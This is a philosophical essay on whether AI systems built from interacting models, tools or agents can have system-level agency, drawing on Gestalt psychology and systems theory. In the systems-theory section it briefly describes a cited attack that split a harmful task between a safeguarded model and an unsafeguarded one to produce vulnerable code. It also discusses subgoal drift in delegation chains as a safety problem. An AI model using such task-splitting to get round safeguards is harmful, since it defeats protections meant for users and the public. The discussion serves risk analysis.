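# Whether Agency Can Arise from the Interaction of Components in AI Systems

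## What it means for an agent to be made of parts

System-level agency is agency that belongs to a whole system and not merely to its parts. Agency is the capacity to represent an environment, hold goals and act to pursue them. Humans have this capacity, many animals have some of it, and people commonly speak of companies and governments as having it ("the bank wants to expand"). Several fields have tried to explain what makes parts into a whole. Gestalt psychologists looked to the arrangement of the parts, systems theorists to feedback, and philosophers of group agency to how organisations form their own judgments. The same question now arises about AI systems because engineers increasingly build them from interacting components, such as modules inside a program, a language model joined to a memory and a search tool, or a team of AI agents. A collective is a set of components considered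 together, whether or not it is itself an agent.

Safety is the main practical reason for asking. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will later interact. If a group can pursue a goal that none of its members has, testing the members one at a time will miss that goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) raises the concern that several simple agents might inadvertently form a larger agent with goals of its own.

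### How much a thing must do to count as an agent

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an agent by three conditions. It has states that represent how things are. It has other states, its desires or goals, that encode how it would like things to be. And it can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in the light of what it represents. For example, a person who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. Without the belief, the desire would not explain why the person went there in particular. The conditions do not mention brains or feelings, and List thinks that robots and organised groups can meet them.

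Other definitions require much less. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described a method of prediction called the intentional stance, in which we assume that a thing is a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. On this view, anything whose behavior the method predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer. Dennett applied the method even to a thermostat, which he described as turning off the boiler once it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough.

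Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, sets a much stricter standard for agency. An agent must be a distinct individual, be the source of what it does, and follow goals or norms that come from its own organisation. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets this standard because it has to eat to survive, and that need determines what counts as success. A language model does not meet it if *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) is right, since that paper argues that such a model neither produces itself through its own activity nor generates its own goals.

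Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency in terms of seven capacities that come in degrees, rather than setting a single threshold: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities. A sponge larva, which swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor, has some of them to a small degree, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room. They note that humans still specify most of the goals of AI agents, but on their account this limits an AI system's agency without ruling it out.

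A very permissive or very strict definition of agency settles the question about collectives too quickly. If a thermostat is an agent, so is almost any feedback device with two parts. If an agent must keep itself in existence and set its own norms, a team of language models could qualify only if the team did as a whole what none of its members does. The three conditions in List allow either answer, which is a good reason to work with them.

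### Modules, tools and teams

AI systems have parts at several scales, and the smallest that matters here is inside a single trained system. Reinforcement learning trains a program by reward, and one common design, actor-critic, has two modules. The actor picks an action *a*. The critic supplies a function *q* that predicts how much reward the action will earn, and the environment then returns the true reward *r*. The actor's objective is to maximize *q(a)*, while the critic's is to minimize the gap between *q(a)* and *r*.

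Neither the actor nor the critic is maximising the reward *r*, yet Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the pair seems to do so. When the critic's predictions are accurate, an action that raises its prediction *q(a)* also raises *r*. If an engineer froze the critic while its predictions were still bad, the actor would continue to favour actions with high predictions, and the reward could well fall. The pursuit of reward therefore depends on both modules and on the information that passes between them.

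The next step up is a single language model with memory and tools. The model turns text into more text, and a surrounding program lets it save notes, search the web or run code, then feeds the results back in. It is hard to say where such an agent ends. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person using a stick, which may count as part of what acts and observes or as an object in the surroundings, depending on the activity. A memory file raises the same difficulty. If the plan for next week's work exists only in the file, drawing the agent's boundary around the model alone leaves out the plan.

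An AI system can also be a team of agents that exchange messages, each with its own instructions and perhaps its own model and tools. If the members are already agents, the question is whether the team is a further agent, not how agency arises from components that lack it. Chai and Railton allow that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) treats it as an open, measurable question whether a given team is an integrated whole or just a collection of agents.

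### Weak and strong emergence

Emergence, in its broadest sense, means that a whole has properties of a kind its parts cannot have. Emergence in this sense is everywhere and explains little. For example, no single water molecule is fluid, and no single point is round. Bedau calls this nominal emergence in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* and notes that some cases are unsurprising, since anyone who knows that the points of a figure are all the same distance from a centre can immediately tell that it is a circle.

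Weak emergence is more demanding. The property still follows from the parts and their interactions, but one can derive it only by tracing those interactions step by step. A traffic jam that forms without an accident is an everyday example. When 22 drivers on an otherwise empty circular track 230 metres round tried to hold a steady 30 kilometres an hour, the traffic flowed freely at first. Then small differences in speed grew as each driver braked a little for the car in front, until some cars stopped and the jam travelled backwards round the track.

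Bedau's clearest example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule about their neighbours. One starting pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, throws off debris in all directions for 1,103 steps before it settles down. Although the rule fits into a sentence or two, the only way to find out whether the pattern would grow for ever was to run it. Even a far faster calculator would have to go through the same steps.

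Strong emergence is a far bolder claim. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, defines it as occurring when truths about the whole do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the parts. The familiar example is a colour-blind scientist who knows every physical fact about brains but, the argument goes, still could not deduce what it is like to see red. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, argues that a kind of free will is strongly emergent as well, while Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any part in contemporary science.

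Claims about agency in AI systems need only weak emergence. A team of AI agents is software, so someone who had the models, the instructions, every outside input and every random number drawn could in principle rerun the whole episode and get the same behaviour. System-level agency therefore need not involve anything beyond the computation. However, behaviour that is hard to predict also occurs in very simple systems such as the Game of Life, and few people think that a pentomino, a pattern of five cells in that game, wants anything.

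### Ability, surprise and agency

Writing about collectives often runs together three different claims:

1. The collective does something that no component can do.
2. The collective behaves in a way that nobody designed.
3. The collective is an agent.

Collective abilities and collective goals are easy to conflate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines emergent collective agency as new collective capabilities or goals that no single agent possesses, so a new ability counts as agency even without a goal. Hammond and colleagues keep the two separate. A termite colony builds mounds very well, though a single termite may be unable to build one, and this is a difference in ability. Saying that the colony has the *goal* of building a mound is a further claim, which Hammond and colleagues would accept only if it helped to predict what the colony does. They also imagine a workflow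 that chains together narrow AI systems for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals, and that could design dangerous compounds far beyond the reach of any one of them. Such a workflow would be alarming even if it had no goal.

The same distinctions apply to human groups. Villagers who cooperate to provide a public good achieve together what none might manage alone, and they may even share intentions about it, but List holds that the agents are still the individual villagers. A company can be an agent even though its founders planned most of how it works, so agency does not require surprising behavior.

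The jam on the circular track suggests that a system can behave surprisingly without being an agent. Nobody designed the jam, and the drivers were trying to do something incompatible with it. It has a position and a speed, but it doesn't represent, want or act as the drivers do. Nothing in it represents conditions elsewhere on the track or how the traffic ought to be. It also does nothing to keep itself going, and it dissolves when the cars thin out.

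Bedau gives a reason to think that a traffic jam is more than a summary of many cars. Once the density of traffic passes a critical level, a jam forms whichever cars are on the road, so the density explains something that the separate histories of the cars leave out. Yet a whole can have regularities of its own, and affect its own parts, without having goals. Barandiaran accordingly classes traffic jams as structural emergence, where many interacting units lawfully produce a pattern, and agency as organisational emergence, where different parts do different jobs that together keep the whole going.

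Saying that the traffic jam "wants" to spread backwards predicts nothing beyond what the density of the cars and the habits of the drivers already predict. The intentional stance can be applied to inanimate things, and Dennett reports an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning wants to find the best way to ground. But such descriptions are useful only if they help predict something. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything can be modelled as an agent that maximises a quantity that never changes, and that the model makes no false predictions because it makes no substantial ones.

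As of early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of simple termite-inspired robots that build large structures without central control, but they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those that run on language models.

### Two coding agents and one program

The hard cases lie somewhere between the villagers and the company. For example, two coding agents might be working on the same program. One user has told the first agent to make the program fast, and another has told the second to keep the code simple enough for a new employee to follow. Each agent meets the three conditions in a modest way, since it reads the code, has an aim and makes edits. Left alone, they may keep undoing each other's work, as the first replaces a plain loop with a clever one and the second puts the plain loop back. Shea's *Representation and Agency* uses "coherence" to mean that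 an agent should not undermine with one output what it aims at with another. Each of these agents may be coherent on its own, but the pair is not, and nobody would take it for a single agent.

Now suppose the two agents negotiate and agree to write clever code in the one function that takes up most of the running time and plain code everywhere else. Their edits stop conflicting. An observer who had never heard of the two users could predict the next week's changes by imagining one programmer with a single aim, which neither user specified and neither agent started with.

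Both agents still have their original aims, though. The first tolerates slow code outside that function because the agreement gives it fast code inside. If the program moved to a much faster machine, the second might have no reason to keep its side of the agreement. The two might then revise the rule as a single programmer would change a plan, or they might go back to haggling. Whether the negotiation has produced one agent whose goal is a compromise, or two agents keeping a bargain for now, depends on how the agreement has changed each agent and the way they interact.

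## The Gestalt view, in which interdependence makes a whole

According to the Gestalt view, parts form a whole when they depend on one another, so that a change in one part changes what the others do or what happens to them. *Gestalt* is German for "shape" or "form". Austrian and German thinkers developed the idea from 1890 to explain how people perceive tunes and figures, and psychologists later applied it to groups of people. If the view is right, the agreement between the two coding agents matters because it changes how each agent depends on the other.

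### A tune that keeps none of its notes

In *On 'Gestalt Qualities'* (1890), the philosopher Christian von Ehrenfels asked whether a melody is just its notes taken together, and tested this on the folk song "Muss i denn". In C major, the first line uses E and G three times each, F twice, and C, D and A once each. In F sharp major, it contains none of those notes, yet anyone even slightly musical hears the same tune. Ehrenfels then shuffled the original eleven notes but kept the rhythm. Nobody would notice that the new line resembled the first without counting the notes.

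The argument relies on the premise that if two things are only sums of their elements, they should be more alike the more alike their elements are. The transposed line sounds the same as the original although they share no notes, while the shuffled line sounds different although it has all the same notes. A melody is therefore something other than the sum of its notes. A critic might answer that a melody consists of the steps between notes instead. But the same steps in a different order make different tunes, and Ehrenfels thought that a critic who insists on these steps in this order has accepted the Gestalt under another name.

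Ehrenfels also described a case closer to a team, in which several listeners each hear a single note of the tune and one further listener hears all of them. Ehrenfels thought the last listener has something in mind that the others lack between them, namely the tune. Ehrenfels also answered the objection that merely bringing notes together cannot create anything new. Something physical, he replied, must already differ between notes heard in one mind and notes scattered over several, and that difference, whatever it is, could also give rise to the tune.

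Ehrenfels still treated the tune as one more element, alongside the notes. The psychologists of the Berlin school, Max Wertheimer (who had attended Ehrenfels's lectures), Wolfgang Köhler and Kurt Koffka, went further. The philosopher Barry Smith explains in *Gestalt Theory* that for Ehrenfels a collection of sensations *has* a Gestalt, whereas for the Berlin school it *is* a Gestalt, and its parts can exist only as parts of a whole of that kind. Wertheimer's best-known evidence, from 1912, was an illusion in which two bars of light that flash alternately in different places can look like one moving bar, although neither flash contains any movement. Koffka said that the whole is "something else" than the sum of its parts, which popular accounts usually change to "more than" the sum.

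### Why similarity does not make a group

Kurt Lewin, a psychologist who began his career in Berlin, applied the idea to groups of people. Earlier writers had argued about whether a group has a mind beyond the minds of its members. In *Field Theory in Social Science* (1951), a collection of papers, Lewin treated the part of that debate worth keeping as an ordinary scientific question about wholes. In his view, a whole has properties that its parts lack, but it is no more real or valuable than they are. He also thought that unity comes in degrees, from heaps of unrelated objects to wholes so unified that it hardly makes sense to speak of parts.

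Lewin held that interdependence, rather than similarity, makes people a group. Farmers all over the world resemble one another in many ways without forming a group. A husband, wife and baby can form a very close group, even though each may have more in common with other men, women or babies than with the other two.

Lewin applied the same reasoning to goals. People who have the same goal or the same enemy are similar, but they form a group only if having it makes them depend on one another. For example, if two coding agents at different companies have both been told to make a program fast, they have the same goal, but neither depends on the other.

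Members can depend on one another in several ways, such as by sharing a fate, and Lewin thought the kind of dependence was as important as its degree. *Kurt Lewin: groups, experiential learning and action research* quotes a passage about the position of Jews in 1939, in which Lewin argued that their common fate made them a real group, however much they differed in character. AI systems can share a fate without exchanging messages. If one copy of a customer-service model insults a customer and the company withdraws every copy, the fate of the other copies depended on what that one did.

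Members may also need one another for a task, as a surgeon needs an anaesthetist. A coding agent depends on a testing agent in this way if it cannot release its changes until the tester approves them. This dependence is a better guide to how the two will behave than a shared fate is, because each has to take account of the other as it works.

Lewin considered how five observers should study a group of five people. If each observer follows one person, the result is five short biographies, and nobody can reliably work out from them when subgroups formed or how united they were. Lewin would rather have one observer record the subgroups and another record the interactions. For a team of AI agents, the equivalent would be to test each agent alone and also record which agents change their work in response to which others.

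### Patterns and functional wholes

In the 1930s, the logician Kurt Grelling and the philosopher Paul Oppenheim noticed that psychologists were using the word "Gestalt" for two different things. Their first paper on the subject dealt with patterns. Luchins and Luchins, in *Concerning Analysis of Gestalt Concepts by Kurt Grelling and Paul Oppenheim*, summarise its definition of a Gestalt as whatever stays the same when one transposes a complex, the way a tune does when a musician changes the key.

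The other thing is a functional whole, a system whose parts determine one another. Köhler's example was electric charge on an isolated conductor, where the density of charge at any point depends on the density at all the others. Three stones on three continents, by contrast, do not form a functional whole. *Logical Analysis of "Gestalt" as "Functional Whole"* (Grelling and Oppenheim, 1999) made the difference exact by first defining dependence. The paper dates from the late 1930s, but the war kept it out of the journal that had accepted it. On its definition, a quantity *f* depends on a set of quantities when *f* has the same value in any two cases where each quantity in the set has the same value. For example, whether some water is ice, liquid or steam depends on its temperature and pressure, because it is always in the same state at the same temperature and pressure.

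A set of quantities is interdependent if each of them depends on all the rest, and independent if none of them does. The pressure, volume and temperature of a fixed amount of an ideal gas are interdependent, since any two fix the third. Many sets are neither, because some members depend on the rest and others do not. Something can therefore be more than a heap without being a functional whole. Grelling and Oppenheim also allowed for degrees of dependence, in which some quantities make others more or less probable without fixing them.

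By itself, the definition includes some cases that it should not. Two copies of a model that receive the same inputs and random numbers will give the same outputs, so the output of each determines the output of the other, although neither copy affects the other. Grelling and Oppenheim's view excludes such cases because they held that only *causal* dependence matters for wholes in the physical world.

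In 1955 Oppenheim returned to the subject with the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Koslicki (2018), in *Unity*, sets out their three conditions for a genuine whole:

1. It has some attribute of its own, which its parts lack and which a given theory cannot fully explain from the attributes of the parts.
2. Its parts depend on one another in a lawlike way.
3. It has a structure.

A pile of three one-kilogram stones weighs three kilograms. No single stone weighs that much, but adding up the weights of the stones explains the total, so the pile's weight does not satisfy the first condition. Rescher and Oppenheim illustrated the second condition with magnetised needles stuck in corks and floating in a basin, with a strong magnet fixed overhead. The needles arrange themselves in rings, and the distance between any two neighbours depends on the number and strength of all the magnets.

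Koslicki objects that this second condition is far too easy to meet. Physical forces act, however weakly, between everything and everything else, so every physical system has parts that depend on one another. Similarly, two unrelated programs on one server slow each other down by competing for the processor, but nobody would call them a team for that reason. The condition is useful only if it specifies which attributes must depend on one another. For a team of AI agents, these would presumably be plans, beliefs and edits, not running speed.

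Koslicki proposes that a whole is unified by the way its parts interact to exercise abilities that require teamwork. The tip, shaft and handle of a screwdriver have to work together to turn a screw. Koslicki adds that the connections between a tool's parts trace back to people outside the tool who designed it or use it. The same is true of many AI teams, since an engineer usually decides which agent reports to which. The teamwork is still real, but the engineer's role is a reason to ask whether the team's purpose belongs to the team or to the engineer.

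### Replacing the models and cutting the messages

Almost none of this work is about AI. Ehrenfels wrote about tunes, Lewin about people, and Grelling and Oppenheim about physical and economic quantities. Smith reports a revival of Gestalt ideas in cognitive science, especially among critics of the "strong programme" in artificial intelligence, but that debate was not about teams of agents. Kagan and colleagues contrast Gestalt views with the systems views that come next. Applying the definitions of a pattern and a functional whole to AI teams, as in the following example, is an extrapolation from the original work.

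Suppose a team of three AI agents has a planner that divides up the work, a coder that writes the program, and a tester that reports faults to the other two. An engineer then replaces all three models with another company's but keeps the same instructions and message routes. If a team is a pattern, this is like playing the tune in another key, and the team remains the same provided that the relations between its members survive. If the new tester approves everything, the coder no longer receives faults to repair, so the pattern has changed even though the job titles are the same. But if the new models respond to one another much as the old ones did, we should expect the team to work in a recognisably similar way, even though it shares no component with the old team.

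A functional whole requires less, because the new agents have to affect one another but not in the same way the old ones did. If a new planner threw out the whole plan at the first fault, the team would be very different, and quite possibly worse, but its parts would be at least as interdependent as before.

Suppose the engineer instead keeps the original models and instructions but blocks all messages. The engineer also gives each agent its own copy of the files, because agents that edit the same files could affect one another through them. The three agents then no longer form a functional whole. Like Köhler's three stones, they don't affect one another, so if the planner changes the plan, the coder carries on as before. We should expect the team to do badly on anything that requires one agent to react to another, even if each agent does as well as ever on its own tasks.

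Whether the pattern is gone too depends on what it consists of. If it consists of live relations, such as the coder repairing what the tester reports, then cutting communication destroys it. If it consists only of the record of what the agents do, it can survive. The engineer could save yesterday's messages and feed them to the agents at the right moments today. With the same files and random numbers, the agents would reproduce yesterday's transcript word for word. But if the tester found a new fault, its report would not reach the coder.

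The recorded messages are a good reason to look for functional wholes when we ask about agency, since an agent must be able to respond when its circumstances change. Patterns are more useful for deciding whether a team is still the *same* team. A company can replace its whole staff over thirty years and remain the same company, and if AI teams can be agents at all, they could presumably survive a change of models too.

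### What "the sum of the parts" means

The philosopher Ernest Nagel reviewed Grelling and Oppenheim's paper in 1939 and later raised the best-known objection to the slogan that a whole is more than the sum of its parts. Nagel pointed out that the slogan is neither true nor false until somebody defines "sum". A tune is more than the sum of its notes if "sum" means the notes in no particular order, but if the sum includes their order and the steps between them, it is hard to see what is left over. Nagel also argued that interdependence does not settle the question, since the planets all pull on one another and physicists still calculate the force on each planet by adding up the separate pulls.

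The objection applies to claims about AI teams. Suppose that three AI reviewers each find 60% of the bugs in a program when they work alone, and that together, exchanging messages, they find 90%. If the "sum" is the average reviewer or the best one, the team does much better than the sum. But the sum could also be the reviewers' separate lists pooled together. If the reviewers miss bugs independently of one another, the chance that all three miss a given bug is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so the pooled lists would contain 93.6% of the bugs, slightly more than the team found by exchanging messages.

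The best reply is to drop the slogan and keep the claim behind it. Lewin had already dropped the word "more", holding that the whole is merely *different* from the sum of its parts. Rescher and Oppenheim came closer to meeting Nagel's demand, because their first condition is relative to a theory. The claim can be true or false once one has named the parts, the attribute and the theory that is supposed to explain it. For an AI team, one could ask whether anyone can predict what the team does from how each agent behaves alone and a stated rule for combining the results. If not, the interaction matters. One way to quantify this is to measure synergy, the information that the parts give only jointly.

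This reply makes the whole less mysterious. The behaviour of an AI team is at most weakly emergent, so everything about the team can be derived from a full account of its parts and their interactions. *Arrangement and the Properties of Parts Manifest in Wholes* goes further, arguing that the appeal to arrangement does not make a whole anything over and above its parts, and that the contrary view relies on a form of emergentism that science has disproved. This is a serious problem for Ehrenfels, who thought of the tune as an extra element. It is much less of a problem for the Gestalt view of AI teams, which only needs to claim that the parts behave differently together than apart.

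### Campbell's criteria for an entity

A definition of a whole does not tell an observer how to recognise one. In 1958 the psychologist Donald Campbell asked when a number of people count as a single entity, and took the answer from the principles that Wertheimer had used to explain why we see some dots as belonging together. Campbell had four criteria:

- **Common fate:** the parts move together or undergo the same things.
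- **Similarity:** the parts are alike.
- **Proximity:** the parts are close together.
- **Pregnance:** the parts make up a good, complete figure, for example one with a closed outline.

A teacup does well on all four criteria because its parts are close together, look alike, move together when someone picks up the cup, and have a clear outer edge. Campbell remarked that people seem more real than groups because the body gives each person an obvious boundary, while a group has none so definite, but concluded that groups can also be real entities, some more so than others.

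Campbell includes similarity among his criteria, although Lewin had denied that similarity makes a group. The two positions are compatible if the criteria are evidence that an entity exists rather than an account of what makes it one. Later psychologists have also used the criteria to study when people *perceive* a group, which is a separate question because observers can be wrong.

There is some evidence that common fate changes how people behave, as well as how they look from outside. *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* describes experiments in which two sets of three people played a game where each side gains by competing but both do better if both cooperate. The two sets competed more when the people within each set shared a common fate. This does not show that either set had become an agent, because three individuals with linked prospects could each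 have their own reasons to compete harder.

Similarity and proximity are poor clues for AI systems because they are so easy to produce. An engineer can run a hundred nearly identical copies of a model on one server without the copies ever communicating. Common fate is more informative, but it can mislead too, since copies of one model often succeed and fail together because they have the same strengths and weaknesses. A boundary may be the best clue of the four. If the members of a team can all write to a shared plan and outsiders cannot, it is at least clear who belongs to the team.

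### From a whole to an agent

List's three conditions require an agent to represent its surroundings, have goals and act on them. A whole may meet none of these conditions, however unified it is. A melody and the charge on a conductor, for example, are unified wholes, but neither has goals. This leaves open how much of agency the Gestalt view can explain.

The Gestalt view has most to offer on representation. Suppose one agent knows that users will call a certain function a million times a day, and another knows that each call takes a tenth of a second. Neither knows that the program needs 100,000 seconds of computing a day, which is more than a day contains. Like Ehrenfels's listeners, who each hear one note of a melody, the agents lack the conclusion until their information is combined. But once it is, one agent may do the multiplication, and then that agent, rather than the team, represents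 the problem. The team would have a representation of its own only if the conclusion guided what the team did in a way that could not be explained by one member knowing it.

Lewin's theory comes close to the idea that a group has its own point of view. Dorwin Cartwright, who edited the collection, writes in the foreword that a group has a "life space", consisting of the group and its surroundings as they exist *for the group*. But this assumes that things can exist for a group as they do for a person, which is a large part of what skeptics of system-level agency would want argued.

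Interdependence explains goals less easily than it explains wholes. According to Grelling and Oppenheim, Gestalt psychologists held that functional wholes tend towards balance when left alone, and Chrudzimski (2013), in *Gestalt, equivalency, and functional dependency*, describes wholes of this kind as "causally self-regulating". But the balanced state need not be a goal. If someone nudges one of the floating magnets, the magnets settle back into rings, but the forces between them already explain the movement, and nothing in the basin represents the rings.

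Interdependence can also come from conflict. When the two coding agents were undoing each other's work, each one's success depended almost entirely on what the other did next, so by Lewin's criterion they were a group before they negotiated, though plainly not one agent. The agreement changed the kind of dependence between them. The first agent now keeps its clever code to a single function because the second looks after the rest. Each has a role that makes sense only alongside the other's, which is close to what the Berlin school meant by a whole.

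The only goals involved may still be the two that the users supplied. If the pair has a goal of its own, say a program that is both fast and readable, we should expect it to find a new division of labour when the old one stops working. By contrast, if someone put a barrier in the basin, the magnets would come to rest wherever the forces on them happened to balance.

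## The systems-theory view, in which feedback produces agency

Systems theory is the study of how the behaviour of a whole arises from the interactions of its parts. Its central idea is feedback, in which the results of a system's actions affect what it does next. A driver who sees the car drifting left and steers right is using feedback. On the systems-theory view, fairly simple parts can make up an agent if feedback connects them to one another and to their surroundings in the right way. Feedback might supply what the floating magnets lacked, since a system that learns from results could find a new way to reach a goal when the old way stops working.

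The fullest statement of this view for AI is *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a position paper from IBM Research. In it, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue that developers focus on what each model can do alone, and so underestimate both the abilities and the risks of systems built from models. The systems they describe include the human who sets the task as well as the agents and their tools. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) similarly proposes that agency may belong to components, networks and surroundings together, not only to separate agents.

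### Functional agency

Miehling and colleagues use a definition that they call functional agency. A system has it if it meets three conditions:

1. It generates actions towards some objective, using information from its environment.
2. It can represent how actions lead to outcomes.
3. When the link between actions and outcomes changes, it changes its behaviour so that it pursues the objective at least as well as before.

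They based this on a causal definition by Kenton and colleagues, which describes agents as systems that would act differently if they knew their actions affected the world differently.

The definition excludes the thermostat that Dennett was willing to treat as a believer. Suppose an electrician mistakenly connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a boiler. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns the air conditioner on, which makes the room colder and keeps the air conditioner running. The device has feedback, but it can't correct the mistake because nothing in it represents what its switch does. Feedback produces functional agency only if some of it changes how the system connects actions with outcomes.

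Each condition comes in degrees. For knowledge of outcomes, Miehling and colleagues borrow a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. At the bottom is noticing that two things go together, above that is knowing what will happen if one acts, and at the top is working out what would have happened if one had acted differently. They grade five systems:

| System | How it chooses actions | What it knows about outcomes | How it adapts |
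|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reacts to the current temperature | Nothing | It doesn't |
| Self-driving car | Uses an estimate of its own state and its surroundings | How steering and braking change its position and speed | Adjusts to conditions |
| Robotic gripper | Uses an estimate of where the object is | How its grip moves the object | Updates its policy after success or failure |
| Language model | Uses the conversation so far | Correlations between prompts and responses | Adjusts to context |
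| Human | Draws on flexible knowledge and beliefs | What would have happened otherwise | Reflects on how to learn and changes it |

None of the five is a team, so although the table gives a scale on which a team could be placed, it gives no evidence about where one would fall. Functional agency is also limited to autonomy over means, so a system can have a lot of it while pursuing an objective that someone else supplied.

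The two coding agents show how a pair could meet the conditions when neither member does. Suppose the first agent can run speed tests but cannot judge whether code is readable, and the second can judge readability but cannot run tests. Then only the pair has a model of how an edit affects both speed and readability. If a compiler update made plain loops as fast as clever ones, plain code might replace clever code throughout the program. We would expect this from a single agent that wants the program to be fast and readable. But we would also expect it if the first agent became indifferent to which kind of loop was used and the second replaced the clever loops with plain ones.

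### How interaction might add agency

Miehling and colleagues think that language models fall short of full agency mainly because they cannot really reason about causes and are bad at noticing their own errors, an ability psychologists call metacognition. The paper describes three mechanisms that might make up for these weaknesses at the level of the system.

One is contact with the environment through tools. Children learn what "round" means partly by combining how a ball looks, how it feels and how their hand moves as they trace it, and each kind of evidence can correct the others. Similarly, an agent that reads a program, runs it and looks at the resulting web page has three kinds of evidence about the same bug. Few people would dispute that tools help, but some of the paper's examples are about improving a single component. AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go entirely by playing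 against itself. The skill it gained is in the trained program, which can use it against any opponent. Hammond and colleagues exclude such cases from their discussion of emergent agency, because an ability that one agent acquires from having others around is not agency in the group.

Another mechanism comes from a theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction fails, the brain either revises its model or acts to make the prediction come true, and over time this is supposed to produce a model of causes. An AI agent could do something similar. If a website is slow every night while a backup runs, the agent could predict that stopping the backup will speed up the site, then stop it to test the prediction. Miehling and colleagues concede that they know of no agentic system that explicitly uses the layered form of prediction the theory describes.

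The argument also contains a tension. Developers train language models largely by reducing their errors in predicting text, and according to Miehling and colleagues the models have learned only correlations. If so, reducing prediction error is not enough to learn causes, and an agent must learn them mainly by acting. The agent finds out that the backup causes the delay by stopping the backup, and would learn much less from correctly predicting another slow night.

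In the remaining mechanism, several agents tell one another how confident they are, compare their own confidence with the group's, and so learn when they are likely to be wrong. The evidence for this mechanism is the most direct, but it is mixed. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes experiments in which pairs of people judged what they saw more accurately than individuals did, because they used confidence as a guide to who was right. But pairs kept relying on confidence even when it was misleading, and then they did worse than individuals.

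Language models can have the same problem. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports debates in which models saw one another's answers, reasoning and confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Average confidence rose by 5.54 points in debates that ended with the right answer and by 10.49 points in those that ended with a wrong one. Several of the models were small, so stronger ones may do better.

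Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, explain why simply exchanging answers may achieve little. They start from a mathematical model in which identical agents count every answer they see as one more piece of evidence. The model works like an urn in which 60% of the marbles are red. If someone repeatedly draws a marble at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, the share of red marbles may rise or fall, but on average it stays at 60%. In the same way, if the agents start with 60% belief in the right answer, their belief after debate is still 60% on average.

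Zhu and colleagues trained agents to report confidence that matched their accuracy and to use the confidence reported by others. Combined with more varied opening answers, this training beat both plain debate and a majority vote on six sets of questions. The mechanism can therefore work, but Miehling and colleagues suggested that a group could become aware of its errors without anyone designing this into the individual agents, whereas Zhu and colleagues had to train their agents to do it.

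### Wholes that do no better than their parts

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) contrast systems theory with the Gestalt view, which they describe as assuming that the whole is always greater than the sum of its parts. On a systems view, interaction may or may not produce complex results. Their own theory follows the systems approach and sorts systems into three classes by how they process information.

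The description is a little unfair to Koffka and Lewin, who both avoided the word "more". But the contrast is still useful, because on the systems view one has to examine each team to find out how interaction affects it. The effect is sometimes harmful. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) cites a test of 15 models in which groups that had to pool scattered facts were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts.

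When a team of agents outperforms its individual members, interaction may not be the reason. According to *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026), the gains from debate often come more from combining the agents' answers than from the exchange of information between them. Hammond and colleagues similarly distinguish emergence from mere accumulation. They describe an attack that used a capable model with strict safeguards for the difficult steps and a weaker model without them for the harmful steps. The combination produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, while each model alone did so in less than 3%. They class this as accumulation despite the very large difference. The attacker had the goal, and the models supplied different skills.

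### One agent sets another's goal

Miehling and colleagues' boldest claim is that a system of two agents can have some autonomy over goals, in addition to each agent's autonomy over how to solve its problem. In the system they describe, the first agent breaks up a task and assigns part of it to the second as a subgoal. They argue that defining the second agent's goal is enough to give the pair some autonomy over goals.

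The subgoal came from the first agent, so it is assigned if one draws the boundary around the second agent and self-generated if one draws it around the pair. But the same reasoning would apply to a single agent that plans. Someone who has promised to buy milk may first look for the car keys, but only as a means of getting the milk. Similarly, if a user asks for a faster checkout page and the first agent tells the second to make fewer database queries, then fewer queries are a means for the pair, whatever they are for the second agent. The pair seems to have no more autonomy over ends than one capable agent would have had.

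The paper has a better argument about long chains of delegation, in which the user's request constrains each new subgoal less than the one before. The second agent might tell a third to store prices so the page doesn't have to look them up. The third might store them for a day, with the result that customers pay yesterday's prices, which nobody wanted. But this drift doesn't show that the chain has adopted a goal, since a rumour also changes as it passes along a line of people without the line adopting one.

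One way to distinguish drift from a new goal would be to tell the agents that the prices are out of date. If they go back to looking prices up, they were still trying to do what the user asked, but doing it badly. If they keep finding ways to preserve the stored prices, the system has something closer to a goal of its own.

Drift is a safety problem in either case. Miehling and colleagues point out that users cannot specify in advance what would be safe in every situation, and that people cannot check every subgoal at the speed and scale at which agents work. Assigning the checking to another agent doesn't solve this, because somebody then has to check that agent.

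### Colonies, bodies and flocks

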